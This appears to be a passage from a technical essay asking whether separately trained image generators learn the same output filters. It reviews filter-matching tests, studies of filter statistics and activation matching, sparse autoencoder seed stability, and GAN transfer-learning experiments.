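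When filters are small, finding that two generators' filters have the same span is not evidence that the generators share filters. A 4 × 4 filter in three colours has 48 numbers, and 64 generic filters span all 48 dimensions, even if they are pure noise. Any two generators of Inkawhich's design therefore almost certainly have the same span. With 6 × 6 filters, as in the churches network, there are 108 dimensions, which 64 filters can't span, so two generators could have different spans. Even then, two 64-dimensional spans must share at least 20 dimensions, and a random 64-dimensional span contains on average 59% of any filter's squared length.

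Whether filters are interchangeable depends on how much of the network is allowed to adapt to them. A strict test would reorder and rescale one generator's channels, insert the other's output filters and train nothing. A looser test, model stitching, joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trainable layer. At the output layer of a DCGAN, stitching can't show whether two generators share filters, because a 1 × 1 convolution can turn any 64 filters that span the 48-dimensional filter space into any others, so the test would succeed even with noise filters. The loosest test retrains everything before the inserted filters, and most of the published evidence comes from this kind of test.

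### Matching filters one to one

A test for the same atoms requires only the output weights of two generators of the same design:

1. Scale every filter to length 1, but leave its mean and sign as they are. In a DCGAN an edge and its negative are different atoms.
2. Calculate the cosine of every filter in generator A with every filter in generator B.
3. Pair the filters one to one so that the sum of the cosines is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing.
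4. Compare the average cosine of the pairs with what unrelated filters would give.

The third step prevents one popular filter from matching several others. Here are invented cosines for two generators with three filters each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Taking the best match in each row gives an average cosine of 0.78, but uses B1 twice. Pairing A1 with B1 first, because they have the highest cosine, leaves A2 with a poor match and lowers the average to 0.60. The best one-to-one pairing matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.75.

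*PhysSAE* (2026) runs this procedure on sparse autoencoders trained from three random seeds and uses pairs of random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size as a baseline. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs features by the absolute value of the cosine and also reports the fraction of features whose best match exceeds 0.7. Neither choice suits a DCGAN, because the absolute value would count opposite edges as a match and 0.7 is a low threshold for filters that are mostly even tones.

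Random Gaussian filters also set too low a baseline. For 64 noise filters, the average cosine after matching would be about 0.3 with 4 × 4 filters and about 0.2 with 6 × 6 filters. But filters that reflect only the correlations between pixels resemble each other much more. In the 2 × 2 colour patch from the discussion of correlations, for example, the strongest component by far is an even grey. If each filter were a random mixture of the patch's 12 components in proportion to their variance, two unrelated filters would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.65, compared with 0.29 for noise. Matching would raise the average further.

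Two further comparisons would help test whether A and B share atoms. The first treats the principal components of the training patches, each in both signs, as the filters of a third generator. If A's filters match these as well as they match B's, there is no need to assume shared atoms. The second replaces B's filters $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is a random rotation of the 64 columns. As in the linear generator, the rotation preserves $WW^\top$, and with it the span and the amount of every principal component, but it mixes the individual filters. The two generators share atoms only if A matches B better than it matches the rotated versions of B.

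A fair test also has to include copies of each filter shifted by the stride. If a filter's pattern occupies only its two left-hand columns, another generator could have the same pattern in the two right-hand columns and make the same images by moving its feature map one position.

No published study appears to have matched the output filters of separately trained GANs in this way. Doing so would take little compute for small networks. Five DCGANs trained on faces and five on churches would give 20 pairs with the same training photographs and 25 pairs with different ones. Comparing the two groups would also show whether any shared atoms are specific to the subject.

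### Statistics of filters across many networks

The largest comparison of weights looks at distributions instead of individual filters. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected about 1.46 billion 3 × 3 filters from 647 trained networks for 11 tasks, including image generation. They scaled each filter by its largest absolute weight and expressed it in terms of the principal components of the filters. They then compared histograms of the coefficients between groups of networks, using

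$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i \hat a_i \,\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i) + \mathrm{KL}(Q_i \,\|\, P_i)\big]$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the two histograms for component $i$, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) and $\hat a_i$ is the share of the variance that the component explains.

The filters of GAN generators were distributed much like those of classifiers and of networks for segmentation and object detection. GAN discriminators were the outliers, with coefficients so close to Gaussian that the filters resembled random initial weights. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that this is because a discriminator can no longer distinguish real from generated images late in successful training. The difference between generators and discriminators fits poorly with the idea that both have the same edge-colour features, though the comparison pools all layers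 and the idea concerns only the discriminator's first layer.

They also retrained classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Most had almost the same distributions each time. $D$ stayed below 0.00053 for ResNet-9, a small residual network, but reached about 0.026 for MobileNetv2, a network designed for phones.

However, two networks can have a low $D$ and still have different atoms. Suppose one network has only the filters $v + h$ and $-v - h$, where $v$ is a vertical and $h$ a horizontal edge, while another has only $v - h$ and $-v + h$. In both networks, each coefficient is $+1$ in one filter and $-1$ in the other, so $D = 0$. Yet the two networks' filters are edges along different diagonals, and the cosine between any filter in one network and any filter in the other is zero.

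The database also leaves out transposed convolutions, so it contains no DCGAN output filters. Where a generator ends in an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution, the database splits each output filter into separate red, green and blue pieces, which removes its colour. In a generator with Inkawhich's channel counts, the output layer also holds fewer than one in a thousand of the spatial grids of weights. Gavrikov and Keuper found the largest differences between depths in the first and last layers, so similarity averaged over whole networks is a poor guide to the output layer.

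Other researchers look for a small set of universal filters in depthwise-separable networks, where each channel gets its own spatial filter and a 1 × 1 convolution then combines the channels. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) relates the eight filters of the "master key filters hypothesis" to idealised receptive fields. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes networks with only ten frozen spatial filters, which are five "universal eigenvectors" and their negatives, and learned 1 × 1 convolutions that combine the results. Such a frozen set is closer to a shared span than to shared atoms, because the network can mix the patterns freely. In a GAN's output layer, each filter fixes a shape and its colours together, and no later layer can recombine them.

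### Matching activations

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares channels by the images and positions in which they are active. It includes three GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) and five networks that take images as input, such as the classifier ResNet50. A GAN generated 1,600 images, which then went through the other networks. For each pair of channels, the method enlarges the activation maps to the same size and calculates their correlation over all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each channel is among the other's five nearest neighbours. Channels from different networks typically matched on about 50 concepts, including object parts, contours, shading and the colour red.

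The matches show that generators and image-recognition networks have channels that respond to some of the same things, but not that two generators have the same output filters. The matched channels can come from any layer, and as in Bau and colleagues' work, knowing where a channel is active doesn't show what it adds to the image. The method also can't compare two GANs directly, because it needs both networks to process the same image, and two separately trained GANs make unrelated images from the same random vector. Comparing weights avoids this problem.

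A follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), extends the comparison to much larger networks. It matched neurons in one-step diffusion transformers, which generate an image in a single pass, with neurons in image-recognition models of up to 5 billion parameters. Two neurons counted as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour. The number of matches grew with the number of neurons $x$ as $x^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain the result.

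Dravid and colleagues attribute the falling share to competition for neurons. In their explanation, networks dedicate neurons to the most useful features, and these neurons match across networks. The many less useful features are packed into mixtures that differ from one network to the next. They studied neurons inside transformers, but an overcomplete output layer could behave similarly, with a few strong filters common to all training runs and a larger number of weak ones that vary.

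### Dictionaries from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders are the closest case in which researchers have matched dictionary atoms between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. On one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with a dictionary of about 131,000 atoms shared only 30% of their features, much less than a single true dictionary would suggest.

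In their experiments, ReLU autoencoders with an $L_1$ penalty were also more stable across seeds than those that keep only the $k$ largest activations, even at the same sparsity. Ganz and Elad used both kinds of method on generators. If the same pattern holds there, directly limiting the number of active atoms might make the atoms less repeatable.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) observed the difference between a dictionary's span and its atoms in trained autoencoders. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations, while removing an unstable feature had little effect. In an artificial model with known features, autoencoders could recover the subspace spanned by a group of features without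 learning the same individual directions within it.

A comparison of generators should therefore weight each matching filter by how much it contributes to the images. If half of the 64 filters match and they make 95% of the contribution, the generators share most of the dictionary they use, but a plain average would show only a 50% match.

Disagreement between seeds may also result from how the coefficients are calculated. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the autoencoder's linear encoder with a separate search for each sample's sparse coefficients, as in classical sparse coding. This made the dictionaries and coefficients substantially more consistent across training runs, in both vision and language models. A GAN has no such search, and it learns its activations together with its filters, whereas an autoencoder decomposes activations that are already fixed. None of these studies trained image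 generators from different seeds, so they don't show whether GANs are more or less consistent across seeds than autoencoders.

### Reusing the layers near the output

Transfer experiments reuse part of a network trained on one set of images to generate images like those in another set. Zhao, Cong and Carin (2020), in *On Leveraging Pretrained GANs for Generation with Limited Data*, started from GP-GAN, a generator trained on ImageNet that produces 128 × 128 pixel images. They froze the two, four, five or six groups of layers nearest the output and trained the rest on the faces in CelebA for 60,000 steps. Freezing four groups gave a lower FID than freezing two. With five or six, the images quickly got worse, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the earlier layers being more specific to ImageNet.

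Next, they also froze the two groups of the discriminator nearest the image, and tested this on three smaller sets of photographs. A second design replaced the generator's unfrozen layers with a smaller network to reduce overfitting. The table gives the FID after 60,000 steps, and "failed" means training collapsed.

| Generator and training | CelebA | Flowers | Cars | Cathedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
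| Original, all layers trained from a random start | 19.48 | failed | failed | failed |
| Original, all layers trained from ImageNet weights | 18.69 | failed | failed | failed |
| Original, layers near the output frozen | 11.15 | failed | failed | failed |
| Smaller, all layers trained from a random start | 16.51 | 29.65 | 11.77 | 30.59 |
| Smaller, layers near the output frozen | 12.42 | 29.94 | 20.64 | 34.83 |
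| Smaller, frozen layers with modulation | 9.90 | 16.76 | 10.10 | 15.78 |

On CelebA, frozen ImageNet layers worked better than new ones in both designs. Starting from ImageNet weights does not fully explain this, because training all layers from those weights gave 18.69. The frozen layers were no better than layers learned from scratch for flowers, and clearly worse for cars and cathedrals. On these three datasets, they became better only with the modulation in the last row.

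Zhao and colleagues call this modulation AdaFM. It leaves the frozen weights in place, but gives each small grid of weights a trainable scale and shift:

$$W'_{ij} = \gamma_{ij}\,W_{ij} + \beta_{ij}$$

$W_{ij}$ is the grid of weights that connects incoming channel $j$ to outgoing channel $i$. Each 3 × 3 grid has two trainable numbers, $\gamma_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ij}$, instead of nine. The scale $\gamma_{ij}$ strengthens or weakens the grid's pattern, and $\beta_{ij}$ adds the same amount to all its weights, so an edge keeps its shape but its average brightness may change. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an almost-red square that turns almost green when its three channels are scaled by 1/9, 9 and 1. After training, the scales were around 1 and none was zero, but their values differed between datasets.

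The experiment is therefore better evidence for shared shapes than for shared filters. Modulation of this kind in an output layer could leave two generators with the same shapes but quite different atoms. Suppose one output filter has an edge of strength 1 in red and 0.1 in green, and modulation reverses the two strengths. Both filters show the same edge, but their cosine is only about 0.2, no higher than a matched pair of noise filters would reach by chance.

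Part of the benefit also comes from training time. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 16 images, so 60,000 steps cover CelebA fewer than five times, while the frozen layers came from a network already trained on 1.2 million images. When they trained the smaller design on flowers from scratch for 150,000 steps, its FID fell from 29.65 to 18.1. The modulated generator had reached 16.76 after 60,000 steps, so longer training closed about nine tenths of the original gap.

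Above all, these experiments don't isolate the output filters. Each group contains whole blocks with several convolutions, all at one feature map size. The original generator has 96.1 million trainable weights, and freezing four groups leaves 79.7 million, so the frozen groups contain about 16.4 million. An output layer with 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters would have 1,728 weights, about one ten-thousandth of the frozen total. The frozen layers could be useful because of how they arrange contours and textures, whatever the final patterns look like. A test of the output filters alone would freeze only the output layer and compare filters from ImageNet with random filters and with principal components.

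### How much the last layer changes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-shot Image Generation with Elastic Weight Consolidation*, did measure the last layer separately. They trained a five-layer DCGAN on CelebA and then continued training it on about 80,000 cartoon faces. For every layer, they calculated the average relative change of its weights,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|\theta'_i - \theta_i|}{|\theta_i|}$$

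where $\theta_i$ is a weight before and $\theta'_i$ the same weight after the additional training. The last layer changed least. Li and colleagues report similar observations for other pairs of datasets and two other designs, including StyleGAN.

The small changes after fine-tuning are more direct evidence than the freezing experiments that output filters learned from photographs also work for drawings. But the network started from the photograph filters, and training was unlikely to replace filters that already worked. A DCGAN trained on cartoons from random weights might have learned different ones, so the small changes don't show that separate training runs find the same filters.

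The measure is also hard to compare between layers. In a DCGAN, batch normalisation follows each hidden layer, so multiplying all of one channel's weights by 1.5 has almost no effect on the images, although it counts as a 50% change. The output layer's scale can change without affecting the images only if the layer before it compensates. Weights near zero also distort the average. An increase of 0.01 counts as a 1,000% change for a weight of 0.001, but only 5% for a weight of 0.2. The cosine between each output filter before and after training would be more informative because it would show whether the filter's pattern had changed or only its strength.

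Li and colleagues also found that the last layer had much higher Fisher information than the others, meaning that small changes to its weights had a larger effect on the discriminator's output. This is unsurprising, because the layer's weights all act directly on pixels across the whole image. They used Fisher information in a penalty that discourages changes to important weights when only a few new images are available.

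### Learning from synthetic shapes

If generators share low-level structure because all images have edges and patches of colour, training on artificial images that contain them should also help. Baek and Shim (2022), in *Commonality in Natural Images Rescues GANs*, trained StyleGAN2 on several kinds of synthetic images and then fine-tuned it on sets of only 100 photographs. One kind, "pink noise", has roughly the frequency spectrum of photographs but random phases, so its pixels are correlated but it has no real edges. Another contains randomly placed lines, ellipses and rectangles. The full version adds a large central shape and fills it and the background with pink noise.

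| First training | Obama | Grumpy cat | Bridge | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.98 | 27.51 | 57.72 | 15.82 |
| Pink noise | 50.32 | 29.47 | 73.82 | 15.65 |
| Shapes | 43.20 | 27.97 | 59.89 | 12.78 |
| Full recipe | 41.62 | 26.01 | 54.02 | 12.23 |
| Real faces | 36.50 | 30.60 | 60.29 | 14.53 |

Measured by FID, pretraining on pink noise was worse than no pretraining on three of the four sets. Pretraining on shapes alone helped on two, and the full recipe helped on all four. The full recipe also beat pretraining on real faces, except on the Obama set, which consists of faces. So a generator can learn something useful from simple shapes that it can't learn from correlations alone.

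StyleGAN2 doesn't learn edge-like output filters, because it produces its colours with 1 × 1 convolutions. Its useful structure must be in the earlier layers, and the same could be true of the network that Zhao and colleagues partly froze.

Baek and Shim also measure filter similarity, but only between filters within a layer of one network. The average cosine in the generator was 0.0083 after training on the synthetic images and 0.0143 after training on faces, and they interpret the lower value as greater diversity. In the last convolutional layer listed, the two values were almost equal, at 0.0318 and 0.0325. That is consistent with similar filters near the output, but two networks can have equally diverse filters without having any in common. Averaging signed cosines can also hide strong similarities, because a pair at 0.9 and a pair at −0.9 cancel.

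The basic patterns that Xing and colleagues found in four datasets resemble each other, but this comparison was also made by eye, and pixel correlations alone would make such patterns look alike.

### Where an output filter can hold an edge

Generators with different output layers can't have the same atoms, however similar their images are. The table lists the last weighted layer of some common designs.

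| Generator | Last layer | One output filter |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 4 × 4 transposed convolution | 4 × 4 pixels in colour |
| BigGAN | 3 × 3 convolution | 3 × 3 pixels in colour |
| Progressive GAN, StyleGAN, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3, R3GAN | 1 × 1 convolution | a single colour |
| Transformers that output pixels | linear layer | a whole patch, such as 16 × 16 pixels |
| Stable Diffusion's decoder | 3 × 3 convolution | 3 × 3 pixels in colour |

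The third row includes the most influential GANs for realistic faces, and R3GAN, a simplified modern design. Their output filters are points in a three-dimensional space of colours, so any three linearly independent filters span the whole space. StyleGAN2 also makes a colour image at every resolution, enlarges the coarse ones with a fixed smoothing filter and adds them all together, so an activation at a coarse level produces a soft blob of one colour. These generators produce sharp edges although their output filters contain none, so a dictionary of edges can't be a general requirement for making realistic images.

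BigGAN's filters are large enough to hold a small edge, but many of them overlap at each pixel. The standard version has 96 channels before the output layer, and neighbouring filters start one pixel apart. Away from the border, each colour value is a sum of 9 × 96 = 864 products, compared with 256 in Inkawhich's DCGAN, and there are 32 activations for every colour value. Reading the filters as a dictionary would therefore require even sparser activations than in a DCGAN.

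Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Many of them work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. In these models, the edge-and-colour reading could apply only to the decoder. Stable Diffusion's decoder is a reasonable candidate because it was trained with a discriminator and ends in a 3 × 3 convolution with 128 incoming channels. But computing each colour value involves summing 1,152 products, and the activations are rarely exactly zero because the activation function lets small negative values through.

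In a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, the last layer often predicts the noise to remove instead of the image. Its output filters are then parts of a correction made at one of many steps, so a viewer can't read them as parts of the finished picture.

Transformers that output patches of pixels are an exception. Each position produces its own patch without overlapping its neighbours, so a filter's picture shows everything that one activation adds. With 768 channels and patches of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, there are exactly as many filters as colour values in a patch. If the filters are linearly independent, each patch has only one decomposition, unlike in a DCGAN. However, these transformers usually have a normalisation step before the output layer and no ReLU, so the activations can be negative and needn't be sparse. The lack of a ReLU also makes it easier for training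 to arrive at a rotated set of filters. Matching the filters of two such transformers would be a good modern version of the seed test, because their patches are large enough to distinguish a localised edge from a wave.
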